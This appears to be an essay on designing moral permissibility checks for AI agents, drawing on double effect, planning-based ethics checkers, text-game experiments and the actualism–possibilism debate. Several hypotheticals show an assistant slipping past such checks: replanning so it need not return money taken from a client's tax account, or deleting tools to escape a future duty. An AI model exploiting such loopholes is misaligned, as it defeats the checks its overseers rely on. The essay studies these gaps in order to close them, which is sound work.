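Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, gives the example of a manufacturer who makes a rubella vaccine knowing that a few patients will die of side effects. Their deaths do not help protect anyone else. A terror bomber, by contrast, kills civilians to frighten an enemy population, so their deaths are a means. A tactical bomber who attacks a military facility might kill the same number of civilians nearby with the same bombs, but those deaths do not help him achieve his goal.

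The same distinction can apply to an email. Suppose Ruth and her colleague Anton have offered to do a large job together. Ruth's assistant writes to withdraw her, and Anton loses the job. The assistant might have withdrawn her because she is in hospital, in which case Anton's loss was a side effect. Or it might have withdrawn her so that Anton would lose the job and Ruth could bid for it alone next month. The email is word for word the same in both cases, so a check on tokens, or even on whole messages, cannot distinguish them unless it also receives the plan.

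Jonathan Bennett objected that agents can get around the doctrine by describing their intentions carefully. A terror bomber could claim to intend only that the civilians seem dead. Pruss answers that the bomber chooses to make them seem dead by killing them, so he does intend their deaths. But he thinks a more elaborate case is harder to answer. A magnate offers to save a million people from famine if you sneak into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. You see the zookeeper first and shoot him because he is a mammal. His being human plays no part in explaining what you do, so it seems you never intended to kill a human.

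Pruss responds by asking what an agent accomplishes instead of what they intend. An agent accomplishes any event that fulfills part of their plan, however we describe that event. The death of the first mammal you saw is also the death of the zookeeper, so you accomplished the zookeeper's death and did something intrinsically wrong.

Bennett had noticed that this brings back the dispute about individuation. If every description picks out a different event, as on a view like Goldman's, the terror bomber can claim to have accomplished the civilians' deaths-as-a-means-to-peace and not simply their deaths. If many descriptions pick out one event, exploding the bombs and killing the civilians are the same event, which seems to condemn the tactical bomber. Pruss accepts the second view but denies that it condemns the tactical bomber, because the explosion causes the deaths and a cause is never identical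 to its effect. The bomber therefore accomplishes the cause of the deaths. That cause need not be evil in itself, since almost anything, even drinking a cup of water, can cause a death in the right circumstances.

An engineer applying this rule would need to give the check the plan's structure, which shows what each step is meant to achieve. The check would also need a full description of the results, including features that played no part in the AI's choice.

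### A working plan checker

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) built a formal method for checking plans in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. They chose not to check each action separately because of the surgeon's problem. A utilitarian check on single actions would forbid any action that temporarily made things worse, even if a much better outcome depended on it.

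A planning problem in their system consists of a set of variables that describe the world, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A fact is a variable with a particular value, such as "the translation is finished", and a state gives a value to every variable. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which change the facts. For Ruth's assistant, "send the translation" would have the precondition that the translation is finished and the effect that the client has it. The system also includes events that happen at fixed times whatever the agent does. A sequence of actions counts as a plan only if the agent can carry it out from the initial state and it achieves the goal.

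A function u gives every action and every fact a moral value, which is negative for bad, zero for neutral and positive for good. The value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts, and when consequences matter, the system judges a plan by its final state, sₙ. An action's value is independent of the values of its effects, so a modeler can treat lying as bad even when it does no harm.

Lindner and colleagues test their definitions on two versions of the trolley problem. In the classic version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The five are worth 5 alive and −5 dead, and the one man is worth 1 alive and −1 dead. The act of pulling the lever is neutral, but the act of pushing the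 man has a value of −1. The goal in both cases is that the five survive.

| Principle | When a plan passes | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | u(a) ≥ 0 for every action a in the plan | approved | rejected |
| Utilitarianism | u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every final state s′ the agent could reach | approved | approved |
| Do no harm | every bad fact in sₙ would still hold if the agent left out any part of the plan | rejected | rejected |
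| Asimov's first law | every bad fact in sₙ would hold at the end of every alternative plan | rejected | rejected |
| No instrumental harm | no bad fact in sₙ is a means to a goal | approved | rejected |
| Double effect | the plan meets five conditions, listed below | approved | rejected |

Pulling the lever leads to a final state worth 5 − 1 = 4, while doing nothing leads to one worth 1 − 5 = −4. Pulling the lever is therefore permissible under utilitarianism, and doing nothing is not. The do-no-harm principle reverses both verdicts. If we remove the pull from the plan, the man on the side track survives, so the plan causes his death. If the agent does nothing, five people die, but the plan contains no action whose removal would save them.

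The principle based on Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics also forbids letting avoidable harm happen. In both trolley cases, it rejects every plan, including doing nothing, because each plan results in the death of someone whom another plan would have saved.

To decide whether a fact is a means, the system deletes it from the effects of one or more actions and reruns the plan. If the plan no longer reaches a goal it reached before, the fact was a means to that goal. In the classic case, the five survive even if we delete the man's death, because the trolley has already changed tracks. In the footbridge case, if we delete the effect that the man is lying dead on the track, the trolley kills the five, so his death was a means.

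Double effect combines several of these tests. A plan passes if it passes the deontological test and the test for instrumental harm, at least one of its goals is good, none of its goals is bad, and its final state has positive value. Pushing the man fails the first test because pushing is bad in itself, and the second because his death is a means. If a system can report both reasons, its users can check them.

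Applying the deontological test to a plan doesn't help the surgeon, because the test still evaluates each action separately. Every operation fails if the modeler gives "cut the patient" a value of −1. If the modeler treats cutting as neutral, every operation passes, but so does every stabbing that the model describes in the same way.

### What each principle costs to check

The principles differ greatly in how much computation they need. Deontology needs the least, because the system only has to look up the value of each action in the plan, which takes time proportional to the plan's length.

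The do-no-harm principle is harder to check because removing actions one at a time isn't enough. Suppose two actions in a plan each break the same window. Removing either one alone leaves the window broken, so the system has to remove both to see that the plan caused the damage. It may have to try every combination of actions, and a plan with 20 actions has 1,048,576 of them. The test for instrumental harm needs a similar search over combinations of effects, and double effect includes that test. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking any of these three principles is co-NP-complete. Roughly, this means that anyone who finds a combination that reveals a violation can quickly show that the plan fails, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

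Checking a plan against utilitarianism or Asimov's law is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems are harder than checking a plan against the do-no-harm principle. The difficulty differs because utilitarianism and Asimov's law require comparing the plan with everything else the agent could do, while the do-no-harm principle requires comparing it only with reduced versions of itself. The difficulty of a check therefore depends partly on which alternatives its moral theory requires it to consider.

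These results describe the worst case, and small problems like the trolley cases are easy. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) surveys similar results for other systems and finds that moral reasoning is generally intractable when represented in modal logics, which include logics of time and obligation. It also reports an exception, a logic of obligation in which a computer can efficiently work out what is allowed, whether in the weak sense that no rule prohibits it or the strong sense that a rule explicitly permits it.

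Another approach is to build the principle into the planner, so that it produces only permissible plans. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, do this for three principles. For deontology, they delete every bad action from those the planner can use. For utilitarianism, their method goes through possible final states from best to worst and uses the planner to check whether each one is reachable. If the best reachable state doesn't achieve the user's goal, the method reports that no permissible plan exists.

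Krarup and colleagues also use a simpler test, under which a plan causes a harm if the harm holds at the end and was an effect of some action in the plan. This avoids the search through combinations, but it also counts the agent as causing a harm that would have happened anyway. Both tests give the same verdicts in the lever case, so the trolley problem alone can't show which is better.

### An experiment on single actions

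Most machine learning systems have no explicit plan to check, and researchers have often penalized single actions instead. An early example is *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* by Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021). They used 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, in which players type commands and read what happens. A team spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code, marking morally significant events and rating their severity from 1 to 3.

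Their agent used the language model GPT-2 to suggest commands and reinforcement learning to choose among them. To add an "artificial conscience", the researchers turned each suggested command into a short sentence beginning with "I" and gave it to a second language model trained on everyday moral judgments. If the command's immorality score exceeded a threshold, they subtracted 10 from its action value, which usually ruled it out. The second model received only the command, without a description of the scene or the agent's goal.

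The researchers trained the agent from five different starting points in each game. They measured immorality by adding up the severity of the agent's harmful actions toward others in each episode of at most 100 actions.

| Player | Immorality | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the penalty | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Agent with the penalty | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Agent with a penalty based on the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
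| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The penalty reduced immorality by 39 percent and made almost no difference to progress. (The paper's text gives 64 percent, which doesn't match its own averages.) When the true labels replaced the second model's predictions, immorality almost disappeared. This is good evidence that a check on single actions can prevent a lot of pointless harm.

However, we can learn little from it about harm that serves a purpose, because the agents completed less than 4 percent of the games. The human experts finished the games and did much more harm in total, but less for each percent of progress than the agent with the penalty. Of the experts' actions that earned points, Hendrycks and colleagues labeled 17.2 percent immoral. They applied this label to any action with a bad aspect, even if something else might outweigh it. By this standard, a surgeon's incision could count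 as immoral, and a ban on such actions would prevent the operation.

A later paper, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer loss in score. It used ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a larger collection of text games with moral labels. An agent trained only to score points averaged 29.67 and committed 62 percent more ethical violations than an agent that chose at random. Training with an artificial conscience cut the excess to about 6 percent and lowered the score to 27.65.

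Mujtaba and colleagues tried to control agents without retraining them by mixing the trained agent's probability for each action with probabilities from moral classifiers, which receive the scene as well as the action. With equal weights, violations fell to about the level of random play, but the score fell to 15.6. When the classifiers had full control, violations were about 5 percent below random and the score was 11.9, no better than random play.

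The method of control matters, since the agent trained with a conscience kept most of its points. But the agents in the 2021 experiment had made so little progress that they had little to lose.

### Weaknesses of plan checks

One weakness of checking plans is that the verdict can depend on how someone describes the plan. Suppose an engineer models the footbridge case as a single neutral action, "stop the trolley", whose effects are that the trolley stops and the big man dies. The plan now passes the double effect test. It contains no bad action, and if we delete the man's death from the effects, the trolley still stops and the five still survive, so his death no longer counts as a means. Yet the agent would still push the man, because the engineer has only described the same plan in less detail.

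Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, propose a rule that limits this freedom. They evaluate an action together with the agent's reasons for it, and ask whether the agent could rationally believe that those reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way. Suppose a thief steals a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone stole in these circumstances, the shop would improve its security and he could no longer get away with it, so the theft is unethical. He might try to avoid this result by describing his plan as stealing a watch with a green strap on the third of March, since shops could tolerate that even if everyone did it. Kim and colleagues therefore require the reasons to be as general as the agent's actual justification. The thief would have stolen anything he wanted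 and could get away with, so the strap and date don't belong in the description.

This works for the reasons in a plan but not for its results. The zoo killer's most general reason refers only to a mammal, so a description that general would omit the zookeeper's death. A check needs general descriptions of why the AI acts and detailed descriptions of what it does to people. Nobody has a complete method for producing the detailed ones. In the systems above, a human modeler decides which facts to include.

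The modeler must also explicitly record any harm that still matters after it has ended. Lindner and colleagues evaluate final states, so their do-no-harm principle permits an agent to injure someone as long as the injury heals before the plan ends. This allows the surgeon to operate, but it also allows a torturer to hurt victims if he then treats their wounds and they heal in time. The researchers suggest adding a fact that becomes true when harm occurs and stays true forever.

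An AI may also change its plan while carrying it out. In an experiment that Nallur describes, Vanderelst and Winfield gave a robot a module that predicted the consequences of its behavior every few seconds. If the module predicted a violation of Asimov's laws, it interrupted the plan and set new goals, which it could replace again if the world changed. So the plan that passes a check may not be the one the AI carries out, and checking each new plan separately doesn't solve this problem.

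Suppose the assistant plans to take €200 from the account where Ruth saves for her taxes, pay Anton to finish the translation, and return the money when the client pays. It is bad for the tax money to be missing, but it would be back by the end of the plan, so the plan passes the do-no-harm test. After paying Anton, the assistant makes a new plan that doesn't include returning the money. The money was already missing when this plan began, and leaving out parts of the plan wouldn't bring it back, so the new plan passes too. A single plan to take the money and not return it would have failed.

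An engineer could close this gap by making the check start from the original situation and include everything the assistant has already done. The new plan would then fail the check, because without the withdrawal the money would still be there. But if the client goes bankrupt and the assistant has no other way to replace the money, every plan available to it will fail.

Finally, an AI may leave a plan unfinished. The operation was worth 7 if the surgeon completed it, but an incision alone was worth −3. If something might interrupt her, the check should use the expected value, 7p − 3(1 − p), where p is the probability that she finishes. Cutting is then better than doing nothing only if p is above 0.3. This approach is reasonable for a power cut, but much less obviously right when the plan would fail only because the agent itself would not finish it.

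## Whether an AI should count on its own future wrongdoing

Philosophers generally agree that an agent should allow for power cuts, broken machines and other people's mistakes when choosing what to do, but they disagree about whether it should also allow for its own future misconduct. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced in 1986.

### Professor Procrastinate

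A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper that the student will soon present to employers. If she agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else, receive mediocre comments and get a second-rate job. If she agrees and then doesn't review it, the student will get no job. She is able to write the review, but if she agreed, she would freely choose not to. Gustafsson gives the three outcomes the values 3, 2 and 1.

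Actualists judge each answer by what would follow it. If the professor agreed, she wouldn't write the review, so agreeing is worth 1. Declining is worth 2, so they conclude that she ought to decline. Possibilists find the best course of action open to her over the rest of her life and hold that she ought to do every part of it. That course is to agree and then write the review, so they conclude that she ought to agree. In reinforcement learning terms, agreeing has an action value of 1 under the policy she will follow and 3 under the best policy she could follow.

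According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two sides disagree about which of the things the professor can do are morally relevant options. They can both accept that she can agree to write the review and that, once she has agreed, she can write it. Both sides usually assume that an agent must do what is best, but the dispute arises on any theory that gives people some reason to bring about good outcomes. On either view, a check with a slack of 1 would approve both answers here, but only because the gaps between the values are small.

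An AI could easily be in the professor's position. Suppose a client asks Ruth's assistant to proofread a contract by Thursday. The assistant has time, but it always puts new messages ahead of old tasks, so it would miss the deadline if it accepted. If it declines, the client will hire someone slightly worse. A possibilist check approves accepting the job, and an actualist check approves declining it.

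### Objections to possibilism

The most influential objection to possibilism is that doing what it requires can lead to the worst available outcome. The professor's student only loses a job, but Cohen and Timmerman describe a case with higher stakes in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*. Alice has promised to attend her ex-partner's wedding, and the best thing she could do is go and stay sober. But if she went, she would get drunk, drive home and kill three pedestrians, whatever she decides beforehand. Possibilism still implies that she ought to go, because she could stay sober.

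Patricia Greenspan and Michael Zimmerman reply by distinguishing two kinds of obligation. Alice has an unconditional obligation to go to the wedding and stay sober, but she may also have a conditional obligation to stay at home, given that she would drink if she went. This distinction makes possibilism sound less reckless, but a check has to return one set of approved actions. It would approve going to the wedding if it used only unconditional obligations, and staying at home if it used the conditional one. The second result depends on predicting Alice's future wrongdoing, as actualists recommend.

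Another objection is that a friend who knew the professor well would tell her to decline, which suggests that she ought to decline. Erik Carlson and Fred Feldman reply that giving advice is itself an act, so advisers should say whatever will have the best result, even if it is false. Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though he ought to.

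This is a good defense of possibilism, but it has the odd implication that a possibilist engineer could have a moral reason to build an actualist check, even if possibilism is the correct account of what the AI ought to do. The engineer is in much the same position as the adviser. If the AI would accept tasks and then abandon them, the best thing the engineer can do may be to install a check that rules out accepting them.

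Christopher Woodard argues that possibilism looks wrong when only the agent's own interests are at stake. Smith would benefit from a trip, but if she bought a plane ticket, she would be too frightened to board. It is hard to believe that she should buy the ticket merely because she could board. Zimmerman answers that possibilism applies the same standard to prudence and morality, since in both cases only what the agent controls matters. This is consistent, but possibilism still implies that Smith should waste her money on a ticket she won't use.

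Possibilism can also be too lenient. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson imagine Andy, who could spend tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, and could give his spare money to charity tomorrow either way. Playing and then giving would be as good as reading and then giving. But if Andy plays tonight, he will spend the money on more games, whereas if he reads Singer, he will give it away. Possibilism permits him to play because he could still give the money tomorrow. It could similarly permit an AI to skip a correction to its own bad habits because it could behave well without one.

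### Objections to actualism

Actualism seems to excuse people because they have bad characters. A conscientious colleague with the same time and skill as the professor would have to agree to review the paper, but the professor escapes this duty because she would let the student down. Actualists reply that ignoring her character would lose the student a job. That is a good reason for her to decline, but it doesn't explain why she should count as having done nothing wrong.

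Actualism can also require terrible acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a murderer who can refrain from killing anyone at either of two times. If he kills one person at the first time, he will kill nobody at the second, but if he kills nobody at the first, he will kill ten people at the second. Actualism implies that he ought to kill the one person, because one death is better than ten, even though nothing forces him to kill anyone.

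Letting an AI count on its own future wrongdoing is a serious problem for a permissibility check, because the AI's bad dispositions would expand what it was allowed to do. The check would allow an AI to kill one person if it would otherwise kill ten, but would forbid the same killing by a harmless AI.

An engineer could let predicted lapses count against taking on a task but never in favor of an act the check would otherwise forbid. The professor would then decline the review, and the murderer would have to refrain today. But if the prediction about the murderer is correct and nobody stops him, ten people die instead of one. The engineer would also need an independent list of forbidden acts, which a purely consequentialist check doesn't have.

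### Duties that depend on the list

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter keep actualism but make every duty relative to a set of options. If the professor's options are agreeing (worth 1) and declining (worth 2), she ought to decline. If her options are agreeing and reviewing (worth 3), agreeing and not reviewing (worth 1), and declining (worth 2), she ought to agree and review. She can't fulfill both duties, because she can't both agree and decline. Jackson and Pargetter also have to deny that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. On their view, the professor ought to agree and review, but it isn't true that she ought to agree.

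In *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), Jackson and Pargetter insist that an ethical theory must not make it impossible for people to do everything they ought to do. They think their view meets this standard because the professor's duty to decline would disappear if she agreed and wrote the review. Gustafsson later gave the same reason in defending binary act consequentialism.

*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, argues that this defense fails if the professor's lapse is only probable. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that she would write the review. Agreeing has an expected value of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 for declining, so she ought to decline. Suppose she agrees anyway and does write the review. She took the best possible course, but she still violated her duty to decline, because when she agreed there was a 90 percent chance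 that she wouldn't write it.

The post concludes that she simply ought to decline. She can respond to reasons only one act at a time, so she has no further duty to agree and then write the review, although it would be desirable if she did both. For an AI, predictions of future behavior will usually be probabilities. With the professor's values, an actualist check would approve agreeing only if the chance of the review being written were at least one half. *Probabilism*, a 2023 paper, develops an alternative to both actualism and possibilism for agents whose future choices are still open.

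Jackson and Pargetter's view also gives an engineer no reason to use one list of options instead of another. Two engineers could accept it and build checks that give different verdicts on declining, because one listed answers and the other listed whole courses of action. The second check would approve agreeing and reviewing. If the professor used it, she would agree but not review, and the student would get no job.

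### What the agent can secure now

Holly Goldman's *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection* (1976) argues that duties change with time. A teacher who has promised to give her class a list on Wednesday puts off preparing it and arrives without one. By then she can't give them the list, so if people are only obligated to do what they can do, she no longer has a duty to. But she could still have prepared it on Tuesday night, so she had the duty then, which explains what she did wrong. An AI's permissibility check should therefore also specify the time at which each verdict applies.

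In the same article, Goldman avoids conflicting duties by working forward through time. The agent first considers only the acts available now, judges each by what would follow it, and selects the best. The agent then does the same for the next moment, taking the first act as done. So the professor ought to decline, and Goldman doesn't need to say what she should do after agreeing.

Goldman later noticed that an agent can go wrong by taking its present behavior for granted. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. Changing lanes is illegal and would disrupt traffic, but she is about to change lanes anyway, without accelerating. Her options rank as follows:

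| Rank | What Jones does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stays in her lane and doesn't accelerate |
| 2 | Changes lanes and accelerates |
| 3 | Changes lanes and doesn't accelerate |
| 4 | Stays in her lane and accelerates, hitting the truck |

Jones should stay in her lane if we assume she won't accelerate, and she should accelerate if we assume she will change lanes. If she follows both pieces of advice, she hits the truck. An AI could cause the same accident if separate checks evaluated its steering and speed, and each treated the other output as fixed.

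Goldman's revised view is that agents shouldn't treat anything they control at that moment as fixed. A course of action is available to an agent only if she would follow it if she wanted to now. Her primary obligation is to take the best available course. She also has a secondary obligation, which takes into account even the failings she could correct now. Fulfilling the secondary obligation is better than violating both.

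The professor's obligation therefore depends on why she wouldn't write the review. If she is weak-willed, nothing she could decide today would get it written, and her primary obligation, in Goldman's sense, is to decline. If she is insincere, she would agree while already planning not to write it, but would write it if she decided today to do so. Her primary obligation is then to agree and write the review, and if she won't do that, her secondary obligation is to decline.

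Michael McKinsey allows more levels of obligation. Suppose Ben can press no button and kill nobody, or press one of three buttons, which kill one, two and three people respectively. If he presses the third button, he violates a primary obligation to press nothing, a secondary obligation to press the first button and a third-level obligation to press the second. A check built this way could rank options for an AI that won't take the best one. But if the AI may do only what is permissible, the check still needs a cutoff between permissible and impermissible options.

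Under Portmore's securitism, an agent's options also depend on what she can bring about by deciding now, but a course of action counts as an option only if she would follow it given some intentions and permissible attitudes that she could have now. For example, suppose that at 2 p.m. Doug can make sure he eats a healthy dinner at 6 p.m. only by convincing himself, irrationally, that his life depends on it. He isn't obligated to hold an irrational belief, so he isn't obligated at 2 p.m. to eat the healthy dinner. For the same reason, a check based on securitism wouldn't require an AI to deceive itself in order to behave well later.

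Securitism doesn't require an agent to intend every step in advance. A student may be able to secure a PhD now even though she can't yet intend to write about an idea she hasn't studied. This makes securitism practical for an AI doing long tasks, because it needs only a present intention that would in fact lead to good conduct later.

Securitism agrees with Goldman's primary obligation about both professors. Securitism seems a natural rule for a check, since a check can control only the decision in front of it. But Timmerman and Cohen, in *Moral Obligations* (2016), describe a case in which rules of this kind seem too lenient. Gabi has $500. If she still has it tomorrow, she can use it to buy a games console or save three lives. No intention she can form today would lead her to save them, although tomorrow she could do so just by deciding to. She knows this, so she buys the console today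 to avoid doing wrong tomorrow.

If permissibility depends only on what Gabi can secure today, she may buy the console today, although buying it tomorrow would be wrong. She must buy it today if doing so would make the three people's deaths less painful. An AI with this check could escape a future duty by spending the money or deleting the tools it would need to fulfill that duty.

### Duties that reverse

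Jacob Ross raises another problem for securitism. Sally is about to be kidnapped by Satanists, who will corrupt her character through no fault of her own. Nothing she can intend now will stop her from killing her child in five years, but she can make sure now that she uses the less painful of two methods. When the time comes, she will be able to refrain simply by deciding to. Securitism implies that she now has a duty to kill the child by the less painful method in five years, but that she will then have a duty not to kill the child at all.

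Ross's amendment requires an agent, at each future time, to do the best she can then secure. She may treat a future act as fixed only if it doesn't depend on what she will intend later. Sally therefore ought, even now, to be someone who will refrain in five years. The amendment changes little for the weak-willed professor, who still ought to decline the review, but ought to write it if she agrees anyway.

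Cohen and Timmerman argue that the amendment fails because Ross's formula still implies that Sally has a present duty to kill the child. But in their earlier entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they read the formula as not implying this. The earlier reading seems right, because whether Sally kills the child depends on what she intends in five years, so she may not now treat the killing as fixed.

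Securitist duties can also reverse when the agent does nothing wrong. In another version of the wedding case, Alice has four possible evenings:

| Evening | Value |
|---|---|
| Attend the wedding and stay sober | 20 |
| Attend the wedding and drink | −20 |
| Stay at home and do research | 15 |
| Stay at home and play video games | 5 |

Whatever Alice decides beforehand, she would drink if she attended the wedding and play video games if she stayed at home. An evening of video games is the best she can secure in advance, so she has an advance duty to play them. But once she is at home, she can choose to do research, so she then has a duty to do that instead.

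Cohen and Timmerman think this is a serious defect, because a fully rational agent can't decide to do something while knowing that she will have decisive reason not to do it when the time comes. If Alice is fully rational, securitism therefore seems to require a decision she can't make.

A check that runs before every choice can avoid this problem by treating later steps as predictions. It approves Alice's staying at home on the prediction that she will play video games and not drink at a wedding, but it doesn't approve the games. When the evening comes, it runs again and approves only the research. A check that approves a whole plan once, at the start, can't do this.

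### Two kinds of "ought"

Timmerman and Cohen think actualists and possibilists are each right about something, so they propose a hybrid view with two kinds of "ought". In the version they call single obligation hybridism, an agent is morally obligated to follow the best course she could take, as possibilists claim. In a separate, practical sense, she ought to minimize her wrongdoing, given what she can control now. The weak-willed professor is morally obligated to agree and review, but practically she ought to decline, even though declining is morally wrong. In the other version, dual obligations hybridism, both kinds of "ought" are moral obligations.

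The hybrid view explains what is wrong with Gabi's purchase, since she remains obligated to save the three people. It also implies that the murderer acts wrongly if he kills one person to avoid killing ten. But if nothing he could decide now would stop him from killing ten later, he still ought, in the practical sense, to kill the one.

The following table shows what a maximizing check would approve for the professor if it used each view.

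| View | Weak-willed professor | Insincere professor |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | agree and review | agree and review |
| Actualism, listing only the two answers | decline | decline |
| Actualism, listing whole courses | agree and review | agree and review |
| Goldman's primary obligation | decline | agree and review |
| Goldman's secondary obligation | decline | decline |
| Portmore's securitism | decline | agree and review |
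| Ross's amended securitism | decline | agree and review |
| Single obligation hybridism, moral obligation | agree and review | agree and review |
| Single obligation hybridism, practical "ought" | decline | agree and review |

Single obligation hybridism fits poorly with a permissibility check, because on this view it is wrong for the weak-willed professor to decline. An AI in her position that had to choose a permissible option would therefore agree to the review and then not do it. The hybrid view avoids this result only if the AI follows the practical "ought", which sometimes recommends impermissible acts. Bostrom's instruction to choose among morally permissible actions rules out such acts.

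An engineer could still use the view by having the check report both which option the AI should take now and whether taking it would be wrong. If the check often recommended options it also reported as wrong, the engineer would know that the AI's dispositions needed correcting.

### Cliff walking

Reinforcement learning has a close parallel to this dispute. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe an agent that learns to cross a grid 4 squares high and 12 squares wide. It starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step has a reward of −1, except that stepping onto a cliff square has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while a route along the top of the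 grid takes 17.

The agent has an exploration rate of 0.1, so on each step it has a 10 percent chance of picking one of the four directions at random. When the agent is on the edge, one of those directions leads off the cliff, so each step there carries a 2.5 percent risk of a fall. Over ten squares, the risk is about 22 percent.

Sutton and Barto compare two learning methods. Both estimate the value of a step by adding its reward, r, to the value of what comes next, but they measure what comes next differently:

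- Q-learning uses r + max Q(s′, a′), where Q is the estimated action value, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. It assumes that the agent will continue in the best way.
- Sarsa uses r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent in fact selects next, which is sometimes a random one.

Suppose the agent steps onto an edge square five steps from the goal. From there, continuing toward the goal is worth −5, moving up or back is worth −7, and stepping off the cliff is worth −113, counting the fall and a perfect second attempt. Q-learning assigns the step a value of −1 − 5 = −6. With the same figures, Sarsa would on average assign it −1 + 0.925 × (−5) + 0.05 × (−7) + 0.025 × (−113) = −8.8. The difference comes almost entirely from the chance of a fall.

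As a result, Q-learning learns the route along the edge, while Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. The edge route would be better for an agent that never slipped, but the Q-learning agent sometimes falls off during training, so it earns roughly −50 per attempt, compared with roughly −25 for Sarsa. If the exploration rate gradually falls to zero, both methods end up with the edge route.

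Q-learning resembles possibilism because it values an action by the best way of continuing, while Sarsa resembles actualism because it values an action by how the agent will really continue, including its mistakes. If the professor's choice came up many times, Q-learning would value agreeing at 3 and Sarsa at 1.

However, the agent's slips are random and it can't prevent them by deciding to be careful, whereas the professor freely chooses not to write the review. Possibilists judge agents by what they can do, and an agent that explores at random can't be sure of walking along the edge without slipping. Possibilists can therefore approve the longer route too. Sarsa's higher score shows that an agent does better by allowing for lapses it can't control, which neither side denies.

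An engineer building a possibilist check would have to separate the failures an AI could avoid by choosing differently from those it couldn't, which may be difficult. For example, Ruth's assistant misses deadlines because it always puts new messages first, and it isn't obvious whether this is a choice or a limitation like poor memory. An actualist check counts both kinds of failure, so it doesn't need to distinguish them.

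### When the list stops mattering

Gustafsson points out a practical advantage of possibilism, which is that whether an option is right no longer depends on how finely the alternatives are divided. Agreeing is worth 3, because its best version, agreeing and reviewing, is worth 3. Declining is worth 2, so it fails whether the list contains only the two answers or all three courses.

The same reasoning applies to any set of alternatives that covers everything the agent can do. Let M be the value of the best course open to the agent. Some option in the set must include that course, so the highest value in the set is always M. An option passes under a maximizing rule if its best version is worth M, and dividing the other options into smaller ones can't change that. Rules with a fixed amount of slack also give stable verdicts, because they too compare each option with M.

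An engineer who uses a possibilist check can therefore work with a short list of options, but when the check approves a general option, this means only that the agent could carry it out in some acceptable way. In the professor's case, the check approves agreeing, the professor agrees, and the student gets no job. An actualist check with both answers on its list would prevent this, but it requires a prediction of what the agent will do later, and an AI's later choices may depend on what the check approves.

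## Predicting choices that depend on the check itself

An actualist check depends on how likely the AI is to do its part later. Suppose the outcomes for the client who wants a contract proofread by Thursday have the same values as in the professor's case: 3 if the assistant accepts and does the work, 2 if it declines, and 1 if it accepts and misses the deadline. Let p be the probability that the assistant would do the work if it accepted. The expected value of accepting is 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p. The value of declining is 2, so a maximizing check approves accepting only if p is at least one half.

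The threshold depends on the stakes. If success is worth b, declining d and failure w, with d between the other two, accepting passes only if p is at least (d − w)/(b − w). Suppose a missed deadline would ruin the client's business, so that failure is worth −97 instead of 1. Accepting then passes only if p is at least 0.99. Slack widens the range of p in which both accepting and declining pass. With the original values and a slack of 0.5, accepting passes if p is at least 0.25, and declining passes if p is at most 0.75.

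This calculation treats p as a fixed fact about the assistant, like a printer's failure rate. But the check will run again before Thursday, and what it approves then will affect whether the assistant does the work.

### When the check also governs the later step

Gustafsson draws the professor's case as two choices, one about agreeing and one about writing the review, and notes that not writing is wrong at the second. The same is true of the contract. Once the assistant has accepted, it can only do the work (worth 3) or not do it (worth 1), and a maximizing check rejects not doing it. If the assistant obeys the check, p is 1 and accepting is worth 3, so an actualist check approves accepting, as a possibilist check does.

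We can extend the result to longer tasks by working backward from the end. At the last step, the check leaves only the best option. So at the step before, what the AI would do next is also the best it could do next, and the actualist and possibilist values are equal there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first. The two views give different verdicts only if the AI expects the check to fail, expects someone to remove it, or expects to ignore it.

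Let q be the probability that the check works and the assistant obeys it at the second step, and let r be the probability that the assistant would do the work without the check. Then p = q + (1 − q)r. If the assistant would never do the work without the check, r is 0, and accepting passes only if q is at least 0.5. If failure is worth −97, q must be at least 0.99.

The argument works only if the check can require action. A rule that always allows doing nothing will let the assistant sit idle until the deadline passes. A slack of 2 has the same effect, because missing the deadline is only 2 worse than doing the work. The assistant also puts new messages first, so it may never face a plain choice between proofreading the contract and not proofreading it. It chooses between proofreading and handling one more message, which does no harm while there is still time. If proofreading takes three hours,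 the check has to reject handling any message that would leave less than three hours.

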